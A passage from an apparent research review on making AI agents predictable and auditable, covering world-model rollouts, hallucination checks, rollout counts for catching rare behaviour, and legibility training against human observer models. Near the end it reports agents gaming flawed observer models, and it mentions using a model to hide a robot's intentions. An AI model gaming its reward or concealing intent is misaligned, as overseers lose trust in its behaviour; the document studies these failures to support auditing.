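With λ = 1, nothing in training pushed the encoder to keep anything except the signal, and it lost most of the observation. Its errors in the signal and in the next latent were about a hundred times smaller than those of an encoder trained only to reconstruct (λ = 0). With λ = 0.5 and a latent of 100 numbers, the encoder reconstructed nearly as well as the λ = 0 encoder, and its error in predicting the next latent was almost 50 times lower.

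No model can predict fresh noise, but the researchers divided the prediction error by the total variance of the latent. The encoder can therefore keep the noise without raising this ratio much, by giving it a small share of that variance.

Small print doesn't help in RPC, because rescaling the latents leaves its information cost unchanged. For a single event, though, the price of keeping unpredictable information can be low. If the shelf robot's latent recorded whether a crate had fallen, which happens one morning in ten, it would cost

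−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits per morning.

Keeping the fine detail of every camera image would take far more bits, so a designer who wants rollouts from RPC that people can audit should probably train it to reconstruct only a short list of important things.

### The same trade-off in robot videos

Scardecchia and Yang then used real videos of robot arms. They adapted an existing image autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) and trained the same kind of video model on each version of its latents. With an ordinary decoder, the trade-off returned. Raising λ from 0 to 0.7 reduced the share of the latent's variance that a linear model couldn't predict from 0.21 to 0.07, but increased the reconstruction error by 54%.

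They eased the conflict by letting the decoder see an earlier frame as well as the latent. Tables and walls rarely move between frames, so the decoder can copy them and the latent needs to carry only what changes. This lowered the reconstruction error by 17% to 25% at every λ they tried. With λ = 0.5, reconstructions from the latents were as good as the standard method's, and the unpredictable share was about half as large.

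The table compares the full methods after equal training. The pixel errors are mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

| Training of the autoencoder | Pixel error, unfamiliar robot setups | Pixel error, end of long rollouts | Error in the next latent | Correlation with real success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, ordinary decoder | 36.2 | 47.9 | 0.232 | 0.51 |
| Reconstruction, decoder sees an earlier frame | 31.5 | 44.6 | 0.212 | 0.49 |
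| The same, plus inferring the action from two latents | 27.9 | 39.4 | 0.155 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus predicting the next latent | 27.5 | 39.1 | 0.046 | 0.62 |

The last column comes closest to an audit. Three robot policies acted inside each video model on 17 tasks, and a vision-language model judged from the decoded video whether they had succeeded. The researchers compared these judgments with the policies' success rates on real robots. The differences in the column are about the size of their standard errors, so they are weak evidence. The latents trained to be predictable had a much clearer advantage when the video model used only two refinement steps per frame instead of ten, with a correlation of 0.67 compared with 0.21 for the standard method.

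Copying from an earlier frame can mislead an auditor. In a rollout, the decoder copies from the starting frame, so if a crate falls later and the latent doesn't record it, the film may still show the crate on its shelf in sharp detail. Scardecchia and Yang found that the decoder relied more on the earlier frame as λ rose, so this risk is greatest for the most predictable latents.

### Two decoders, one sharp and one blurred

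Adding a decoder after training can work very well in a simple scene. In *LePlanner*, Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026) built a controller that plans in the latents of a world model trained without reconstruction, a setup similar to RPC's. Each latent had 192 numbers. To see what the controller was planning, they trained two decoders that had no influence on its actions.

One decoder was for TwoRooms, in which an agent moves through a doorway between two rooms. Its squared error was 324 times smaller than the error from always guessing the average image, so its pictures were nearly exact. The other was for PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. On new frames, its error was only 3.7 times smaller than the error from guessing the average image. Bansal and colleagues advise using the PushT pictures to see where the block is and which way it points, but not to judge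 fine texture.

To separate the decoder's mistakes from the model's, they showed three rows of images. The top row held the real frames. The middle row held the same frames after encoding and decoding, so any difference from the top row came from the encoder and decoder. The bottom row held the decoded rollout, and its differences from the middle row came from the latent dynamics model.

In one TwoRooms rollout, the middle row matched the real frames throughout. The bottom row was accurate for the first five actions, but then showed the predicted agent stuck against the dividing wall, while the real one passed through the doorway and reached its goal. An auditor who saw only the film would have made the wrong forecast, even though the pictures were sharp. In PushT the pictures were blurrier but the forecast was better, with the block staying close to its true position over 25 actions, so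 sharpness is a poor guide to how accurate a film is.

### Details that vanish and details that appear

Some films are wrong because the latent never contained the detail that matters. In the Sokoban experiments, the researchers painted one empty tile blue and asked whether the agent would step on it. The tile had no effect on reward. A full-sized model trained to predict every part of the scene kept the blue tile, but a smaller one lost it. Scardecchia and Yang list similar losses in earlier work, including background texture and, in long rollouts, the orientation of a robot's gripper.

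An auditor can check whether the model loses a detail such as a fallen crate by putting a crate on the floor, encoding the camera image and decoding it again. If the crate is missing from the decoded image, no rollout can be relied on to show one. If the crate is there, the auditor still has to check that it remains in later steps of the rollout, since the gripper's orientation was lost only in long rollouts.

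Other films contain things that don't exist, which researchers call hallucinations. Hansen and Wang describe a model that receives an image of a maze that wasn't in its training data. The decoded image can show the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from the training data, and the model then predicts movements that make sense for those walls.

The easiest check is to compare the film's first frame with the camera image it came from, because the wrong walls are there before any prediction begins. Later inventions need other checks, such as a ball in Pong that jumps back into play after a point. One is to decode a predicted latent ẑ, encode the picture again, and measure how far the result is from where it started:

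u = ‖ẑ − E(D(ẑ))‖.

A picture unlike anything in the encoder's training data tends to give a large u. Another check is to repeat the prediction with different random numbers and measure how much the results differ. Hansen and Wang found that both scores rose with the actual error of the rollouts on 9,000 sequences kept out of training. But u may miss the false maze, because if the encoder has already turned the new maze into a familiar one, decoding the latent and encoding it again may return the same latent, giving a small u.

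In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to estimate, for each part of a predicted latent, the probability that the error is below a chosen limit. They decoded these estimates into a coloured map over the video, so a viewer can see which parts of a scene to distrust. The map only shows estimated errors in the latents, so it can't mark a detail that the latents never contained.

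Automatic warnings still miss many errors. *MEND* (2026) shows a predicted rollout in which a maze agent has drifted by step 17 into a part of the maze that the real agent never visits, although the latent looks entirely normal. Its best detector scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means it would rank a random sound prediction as more suspicious than a random false one about one time in five.

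### How far ahead to look

Small errors feed into later predictions, so long films are less reliable than short ones. If a rollout has a 1% chance at each step of departing from reality in a way that matters, and never recovers once it does, it has an 82% chance of still being right after 20 steps but only a 37% chance after 100.

An auditor can measure the real rate by saving the predicted films and comparing them with what then happened. If the car makes a film every minute, the auditor can compare the frame predicted for three seconds ahead with the camera image from three seconds later. Repeating this for each delay shows how long the films remain accurate enough to use. The comparison needs no labels, and the auditor can do it separately for rain, darkness and heavy traffic. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network on such comparisons to estimate how reliable a new film is before anyone knows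 what will happen.

The auditor should check whether the film shows the right events, as well as how closely its pixels match what happened. A film that misplaces every leaf may still be a good forecast, but one that leaves out a cyclist is dangerous even if everything else is perfect. Accuracy can also be checked only in situations that have already arisen, so a good record in ordinary traffic is little reason to trust a film of an accident.

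### What the behaviour depends on

A film of a car stopping at a crossing doesn't show why it stopped. The cause might have been the pedestrian, the red light or a parked van. An auditor who wrongly assumes it was the pedestrian may mispredict what the car will do at the next crossing.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tried to show people what an agent's choice depended on. Their agent made coffee in a simple game with fictional recipes, and the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object so that the agent failed or took a poor route. All 70 participants watched a video and saw four snapshots. For 37 of them, each snapshot came with a picture of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly. A model trained to predict earlier states from later ones generated these pictures.

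Participants who saw the extra pictures identified what had changed 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who didn't, and they took no longer. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time. The effect is large, but the agents were deliberately brittle, and participants were diagnosing a failure that had already happened rather than predicting one.

A simpler check is to edit the starting image and generate the film again. If the car still stops after the pedestrian has been erased, the pedestrian wasn't necessary for the stop. The edited scene should be ordinary, since the encoder may replace something strange with something familiar.

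An auditor may also want to know what would happen if the agent acted differently, but the model can get this wrong. Hansen and Wang describe models whose predictions hardly depend on the action, so they show the usual future whatever the agent does. If shuffling the actions barely changes the prediction error, the model has this fault. Models of very regular agents may be especially prone to it. If a car has always braked at a certain junction, its model can predict the outcome perfectly without learning that braking caused it.

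### How many films an auditor must watch

Suppose an agent does something dangerous in 1% of situations. The chance that n independent rollouts all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

1 − 0.99ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 rollouts. At ten seconds each, they take 50 minutes to watch. For behaviour that occurs in one case in 1,000, the number is 2,995, or more than eight hours of viewing.

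These figures assume that the rollouts start from separately chosen situations, in the proportions the agent will meet after deployment. Films that start from neighbouring frames of one drive are nearly identical. If the policy and the model are both deterministic, rerunning a start gives the same film.

The figures also assume that the model reproduces the dangerous behaviour whenever the agent would show it. If it does so only half the time, the behaviour appears in 0.5% of rollouts and the auditor needs 598 of them. If it never does, no number of rollouts will reveal the behaviour, and this is a serious possibility because a model has few examples of rare situations to learn from. Seeing no dangerous behaviour in 299 rollouts is therefore weaker evidence about the agent than about the model.

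Computers can make the films much faster than people can watch them. A program could search millions of films for a specified event, such as the car passing within a metre of a pedestrian, so that a person only has to check the matches. But it would miss any event that nobody had thought to specify.

### Which films to show

An auditor with limited time can learn more from well-chosen videos of an agent than from random ones. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested this with 280 people. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected its moves. They then had to decide whether to accept a new policy that matched their corrections more closely but wasn't always better overall.

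Some people saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Others saw them on a random board or on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy scored higher on average over 18 boards.

When the new policy was worse, people who saw the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. People who saw the familiar board chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, worse than chance. They tended to accept the update, perhaps because it had fixed the mistakes they could see. But the familiar board was better for judging whether a good update had helped on that board, with 89.8% correct against 77.7%.

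People didn't notice how much the choice of board mattered. Their satisfaction with the demonstrations was almost the same in both groups, 4.98 for the familiar board and 4.90 for the most different one.

The participants saw real runs, and the researchers could find the board where the policies differed most because they knew the correct scoring rule. An auditor working from predicted films has neither real runs nor a scoring rule known to be correct. If the score leaves out fallen crates, two policies can get the same score on every board even if one drops crates on each. The auditor could instead ask people for forecasts first, then show them the rollouts that most strongly contradict those forecasts.

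Striking films also give a false impression of frequency. An auditor who sees the ten worst of 10,000 rollouts learns what the agent might do, but needs a random sample to estimate how often it would do it.

Another danger of searching predicted rollouts for the most alarming one is that the search will favour films in which the model has made a mistake. Bansal and colleagues faced a similar problem when they optimised plans inside a learned model, so they penalised actions unlike those in their data. Removing the penalty raised the share of planned action blocks outside the normal range from 19% to 65%. Before acting on an alarming film, an auditor should therefore recreate its starting situation in a simulator or on a test track.

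Real tests are expensive, and the warning scores can help decide which ones to run. Hansen and Wang used theirs to choose which real runs to collect, and adapted their model to entirely new environments with as few as 50 real runs. An auditor could likewise use the scores to test the car at the junctions where its films are least reliable.

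## Training an agent against a model of the human observer

A pedestrian can see only an agent's behaviour, not the latents and predicted films that an auditor can study. To help the pedestrian anticipate the agent, a designer therefore has to change how it behaves. One way is to build an observer model, a mathematical or learned model of what a person expects, and reward the agent for doing what the observer model predicts.

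### A bonus for doing the expected thing

Let p_H(a | k, e) be the probability that the observer model gives to the agent's next action a, where k is what the person knows beforehand and e is what they have watched. The agent trains on the reward

r + α log₂ p_H(a | k, e).

Here r is the task reward, and α is the reward deducted for each bit of the modelled person's surprisal. RPC's self-predictability bonus, λ[log m(z′ | z, a) − log φ(z′ | s′)], also rewards the agent when a forecaster predicts well, but the two terms differ in almost every part.

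| | Self-predictability bonus | Observer bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | the agent's latent dynamics model, m | a model of a person, p_H |
| What the forecaster has | the present latent and the action | what the person knows and has seen |
| What it forecasts | the next latent | the action |
| What the bonus subtracts | the encoder's log-probability, log φ | nothing |
| What adapts in training | policy, encoder and model | the policy alone |

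Random choices can be free in RPC, but they cost reward here. Averaged over the actions of a policy π, the observer bonus equals

−α [ H(π) + KL(π ‖ p_H) ],

so it penalises both variety and any departure from what the person expects. RPC's bonus can't tell the shelf robot's clockwise round from the order 5-2-6-4-1-3 or from random orders. On the first morning, the observer bonus favours the clockwise round by 9.5α, and since every order earns the same task reward, any positive α is enough to decide the matter.

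This works only if p_H comes from people and stays fixed while the agent trains. If the designer kept refitting p_H to the agent's behaviour, it would soon predict 5-2-6-4-1-3 perfectly and the penalty would vanish. Then p_H would be another model of the agent, like the action predictor in Trajectory Entropy RL.

Because the penalty is logarithmic, it is infinite for any action to which the observer model gives zero probability. If the model gave swerving zero probability, a car could never swerve to avoid a child. A designer therefore has to keep every probability in the model above some minimum.

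### Plans whose beginning gives away the rest

Someone cooking with a household robot may know that it is going to chop the vegetables but not in which order. *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors* (2024) makes the general point that a person can infer an agent's goal without knowing how the agent will reach it. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, set out to make the "how" easier to guess. They define the *t-predictability* of a plan with actions a₁ to a_T as

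P_t = P(aₜ₊₁, …, a_T | S, G, a₁, …, aₜ),

the probability that an observer who knows the starting state S and the goal G, and has seen the first t actions, correctly infers all the others. When t is 0, this is the ordinary predictability of the whole plan.

Their planner searches the plans that achieve the goal for the one with the highest P_t. It uses the noisy-rational observer, with the cost c multiplied by β, which sets how exact the observer thinks the robot is. If a plan's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps, the cost of the first t steps cancels, leaving

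P_t = exp(−β c(rest)) / Σ exp(−β c(rest′)),

where the sum covers every possible way of finishing. The planner is therefore indifferent to waste at the beginning. It will accept an odd first move if that move leaves only one sensible way to finish.

In one example, a robot has to visit five targets. The shortest route starts at target 5, which makes target 4 an obvious next stop but leaves the order of 1, 2 and 3 unclear. If the robot starts at target 1 instead, people can guess that it will continue 2-3-4-5.

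In a smaller example, a robot must collect crate A, 10 m straight ahead, and crates B and C, which are 10 m beyond A, with B 10 m to the left and C 10 m to the right. The shortest route starts with A and is 44 m long. The robot can then collect B and C in either order without changing the distance, so the observer has a 50% chance of guessing the order. If the robot collects B first instead, the shortest way to finish is A and then C, which is 5.9 m shorter than C and then A. With distance measured in units of 2 m and β = 1, the observer then has a 95% chance of guessing correctly. This route is 51 m long, 15% longer than the shortest one.

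The odd route surprises the person more overall. Its first move, driving to B, has a surprisal of 5.7 bits and the rest has 0.1, compared with 0.1 and 1 bit for the shortest route. An agent given a bonus that counts every action would choose the shortest route, while a 1-predictable planner chooses the odd one because it ignores the first move. Which route is better depends on when the person has to act. The odd route is better for a colleague who can wait for the first move, but not for a pedestrian standing in front of the robot.

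Adding up every possible ending becomes slow when there are many targets, so Fisac and colleagues also tried including only the few most efficient ones. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut produced the same plan as the full sum 242 times for t = 1 and 263 times for t = 2.

### Guessing the order of the targets

They then tested the planner on 200 people recruited online, after excluding 42 others who failed attention checks. Each participant watched three robots, one taking the shortest route, one 1-predictable and one 2-predictable, in squares with five or six targets. The robot visited zero, one or two targets, always the same number for a given participant, and then paused. The participant clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them.

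For each layout, robot and number of targets seen, the researchers compared the model's predicted chance of success with the share of people who got the order right. The correlation was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.91). They had set β to 1 beforehand, so the observer model was not tuned to these answers.

The paper charts the error rates without giving percentages. The error rate was lowest when the planner's t matched the number of targets people had seen. The statistical tests used a finer measure, the number of edits needed to turn a person's guess into the true order. By that measure, the shortest route was easiest to guess before the robot had moved, and the 1-predictable route was easiest after one target. After two targets, the 2-predictable route was easier to guess than the shortest route, but its advantage over the 1-predictable route was not statistically significant.

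Two features of the design probably helped the planner. The researchers chose layouts in which the theory predicted large gains, and participants first practised finding the quickest route themselves, which would encourage them to expect the robots to be efficient.

People didn't always prefer the robot they predicted best. Those who saw two targets ranked the 2-predictable robot no higher than the 1-predictable one, and some complained about its "weird starting points". Fisac and colleagues suggest optimising a weighted mixture of several values of t, but did not test this.

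In a second study, 14 people worked with a real robot that visited five targets projected on the floor. Each participant used a phone to steer a small ball-shaped robot to the third, fourth and fifth targets, and had to reach each one before the larger robot did. People completed significantly more trials with the 1-predictable robot than with the shortest-route robot, and more accurately anticipated the order in which it would visit the targets. Twelve of the 14 preferred it. The comparison was fairer this time because the layouts included some in which online participants had done better with the shortest route. This study is the best evidence that planning against an observer model can help people anticipate a robot and act on what they anticipate, although the sample was small and the robot had only a few orders to choose from.

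### From planners to trained policies

Fisac's planner compares complete plans. A reinforcement-learning agent needs a term it can apply to one action at a time. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, added one to an agent that had already finished training. Such an agent often has an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. They replaced it with

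Q(s, a) + α log P_H(π_R | s, a),

where P_H(π_R | s, a) is the observer model's probability, after seeing the action, that the agent is following its true policy π_R and not one of several others. This rewards legibility instead of expected actions, but the term has the same form.

The test used simulated tunnels where the agent earned reward for stepping on cells of its own colour and had to avoid obstacles. Three other policies each sought a different colour, so an observer guessing at random would have a 25% chance of naming the right one.

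| Weight α | Share of possible reward, own colour | Tunnels finished without a crash | Observer model's probability for the true policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 99% | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 95% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 95% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 87% | 0.51 |

The agent became more legible by steering away from the other colours, and most of the gain came by α = 1. Raising α to 5 added little and more than doubled the crashes. There were no human participants. The observer model used the agent's own Q-values, so the agent became legible to a copy of itself, whose expectations can differ from a person's.

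Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, avoided this by fitting the observer model to people. They had 190 people play 30 games each on a small grid and trained a network to imitate them. The network outputs π(a | s, g), the probability that a person with goal g would take action a in state s. The agent's bonus was proportional to log π(a | s, g), very close to the general form above. Across experiments with almost 1,000 people, they report that the model helped them train agents whose goals people could infer more easily. In a game where a person and an agent had to reach matching goals without communicating, agents that took account of people's beliefs also scored significantly better than the alternatives.

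The method assumes that people expect an agent to act as a person would. That assumption is reasonable for a counter on a grid but less so for a robot arm, because when five people described how they expected the robot HERB to reach for an object, each described a different motion.

### Learning the observer model from judgements

A designer could also train the observer model on people's guesses. Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) designed a network for this in *SLOT-V*. It scores how strongly each point on a robot's path suggests a given goal, adds up the scores along the path, and turns the totals for all the goals into probabilities. Training adjusts the network until its probabilities match how often people guess each goal.

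The labels in the published tests came from four existing hand-made formulas, not from human guesses. The network reproduced those formulas with between 87.5% and 100% accuracy when the goals were in new positions, but this doesn't show that it can represent people. It also needed about 10,000 labelled paths to reach 80% accuracy. If ten people guessed the goal of each path, that would be 100,000 guesses, which Wallkötter and colleagues accept is too many to collect by hand.

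An earlier paper, *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), used a much simpler model, a regression fitted to human feedback. The regression's inputs measured how far a plan was from the plans people expect, and a planner searched for plans that the regression scored highly. In user studies with a simulated car and a delivery robot, those plans scored higher for explicability than the optimal plans did.

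More recent work gives designers finer control over legibility but has not yet involved people. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (Shi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model, which generates paths by gradually removing noise, trained to produce motion at any requested level of legibility from −1 (ambiguous) to 1 (as clear as possible). A second diffusion model turns the path into actions. The observer model is a simple formula that places a bell curve around each goal and ignores speed. In simulated reaching tasks, the robot always reached its target, and its clearest paths were about as legible as those of the best earlier method. Designers can also use the model to hide a robot's intentions by requesting negative legibility, which should interest auditors.

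*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) covers observers who see only part of the scene, such as a person watching a robot pass behind shelves. The agent tracks what the observer would believe about its position and uses this to choose its actions. In one simulated maze, an agent with a clear goal chose a longer route because the observer was more likely to see it there.

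### Whose expectations, and about what

An observer model can accurately describe how people would infer something that they aren't trying to work out. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 45 people repeatedly walked towards a robot in a hallway two metres wide. Of the robot's five controllers, one made its destination clear, others signalled which side it would pass on, and one signalled nothing.

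The researchers measured how early in each encounter the robot and the person were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, in seconds before their closest point. When the robot signalled its destination, this was only 0.08 seconds, not significantly different from the 0.28 seconds with no signal. With the three controllers that signalled a passing side, it was between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds. Anyone could see that a robot in a hallway was heading for the other end, so rewarding the robot for making its destination clear added almost nothing.

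People also rated the robot as more competent when it chose a side based on their movements than when it kept to a side chosen at random. But the adapting robots also did more to avoid a collision, so people may have rated them higher partly because they seemed courteous. When asked whether they could quickly tell where the robot was going, people gave similar answers for all five controllers, which is another reason to measure anticipation instead of asking people about it.

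Observer models can also fail to separate what people want from what they expect, a distinction that *Explicability?* (2018) calls subtle. A passenger may want a car to brake early but expect it to brake late. Pagliarani and colleagues would collect demonstrations of how people want a robot to move, so an agent trained on them might behave as people would like and still surprise them.

The usual way to handle differences between people is to fit the model to the people who will be watching. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) offers some support for this from a related problem, choosing examples of an agent's behaviour that let someone work out the rest. In its simulations, the examples worked best when the model used to choose them matched the one used to interpret them. Yu and colleagues used human participants to test a model fitted to people, and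 the hallway study tested adapting to each person during an encounter. But a car meets thousands of pedestrians once each, so it can only use an average across people.

### Expectations that change with watching

A fixed observer model describes people at one level of experience. After a month with the shelf robot, its owner knows the order 5-2-6-4-1-3 and would be surprised if it switched to a clockwise round. *Explicability?* suggests that the need for explicable behaviour may fade as people get used to an agent's quirks.

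A robot trained to move legibly could also confuse newcomers. In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023), people worked close to a robot for 12 episodes and paused less as they gained experience. In the early episodes, they paused considerably more when the robot's legible motion was slow than when it was fast. The researchers speculate that people stopped to work out what the robot was doing.

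Pagliarani and colleagues propose learning from people's interventions while the robot runs, which would let the observer model change with its users. They have not tested this on people. A person may also leave a robot alone because they trust it or aren't looking, without having predicted its movement.

People's attention also varies. The hallway researchers represent distraction by making the observer model less certain about everything, and they ran a second study in which 45 people answered questions about a recording as they walked. Signalling the robot's side still helped. With two controllers that signalled, the robot and the person were on comfortable passing courses 1.78 and 2.35 seconds ahead, compared with 0.81 seconds without signals. However, people no longer rated the controllers differently. The robot did not adjust its estimate of each person's attention, so whether doing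 so would help remains untested.

### What clarity costs

*Legible Shared Autonomy* gives the clearest measurement of the trade-off between legibility and task value. The computer infers the goal of the person at the joystick and chooses its actions by adding a bonus to each action's task value. The bonus is a weight λ times the difference between the action's log-probability under the inferred goal and its log-probability under the alternative goal most easily confused with it.

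When the simulation paused, the researchers asked 20 people which of two nearby objects the computer had inferred as the goal. Without the bonus, people were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. They were right 96% of the time with a moderate weight on the bonus and 99% with a high one. Some people found the high weight too assertive, and average ratings of collaboration were no better than with the moderate weight. On a real robot arm, the bonus lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds, but people used the joystick 27% less.

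That trade-off is worthwhile for someone who finds a joystick tiring. For a warehouse robot that works mostly alone, a 12% delay on every trip may bring no benefit. The remedy is to choose a moderate weight, and this study tested different weights with people. It did not test cases where the computer confidently infers the wrong goal. The researchers warn that a person might then find the mistake easier to see but harder to override.

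### Satisfying the model instead of the person

The most serious problem is that training searches for behaviour that scores well, and some behaviour scores well only because the observer model is wrong. The more plans the agent searches, the larger this error tends to be in the plan it picks. Suppose the model's estimates of surprisal have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 bits, and the agent chooses among 100 plans that would all surprise people equally. The plan with the best score will look about 5 bits more predictable than it is. With 10,000 plans, the error grows to nearly 8 bits.

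Fisac's correlation of 0.87 is reassuring because it includes plans that the planner had optimised against the model. But five or six targets can be ordered in at most 720 ways, and a trained policy has far more behaviours to choose from.

Lepers and colleagues found two failures in their mazes. In one, they rewarded the agent only when the modelled observer correctly predicted its next action. The agent could then choose "down" forever without reaching its goal, and the observer would predict every move correctly while placing the agent in the wrong part of the maze. In the other, they rewarded the agent for making its goal clear. It returned several times to a spot where the observer could see it because each appearance raised the observer's confidence, although a real person would probably think something was wrong with the agent.

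Adding a penalty for each move stopped the endless "down" moves, but this was tested only in simulation. The agent that kept returning to be seen already had such a penalty, so one that is too small may leave odd behaviour in place. Dragan and Srinivasa used a stricter version of the same idea, capping the total penalty for a path, and it helped when they tested it on people. Lepers and colleagues also gave the observer model the hypothesis that the agent was acting at random, and penalised the agent when that hypothesis became likely. Their agent then went straight to its goal, but this test also had no human observers.

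Even with these remedies, a designer needs to test the agent with people. The designer can recruit people whose answers were not used to build the observer model, ask them to predict what the trained agent will do, and compare their success rate with the rate the model predicted. If people do much worse, the agent has learned to score well on the model without becoming as predictable to people as the model indicated.

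Even a perfect observer model wouldn't solve the auditor's problem with rare behaviour. If people give an unusual response a 1 in 1,000 chance, the agent loses about 10α in reward each time it responds that way. Training will still keep the response wherever it adds more reward than that, as it would under RPC's penalty.
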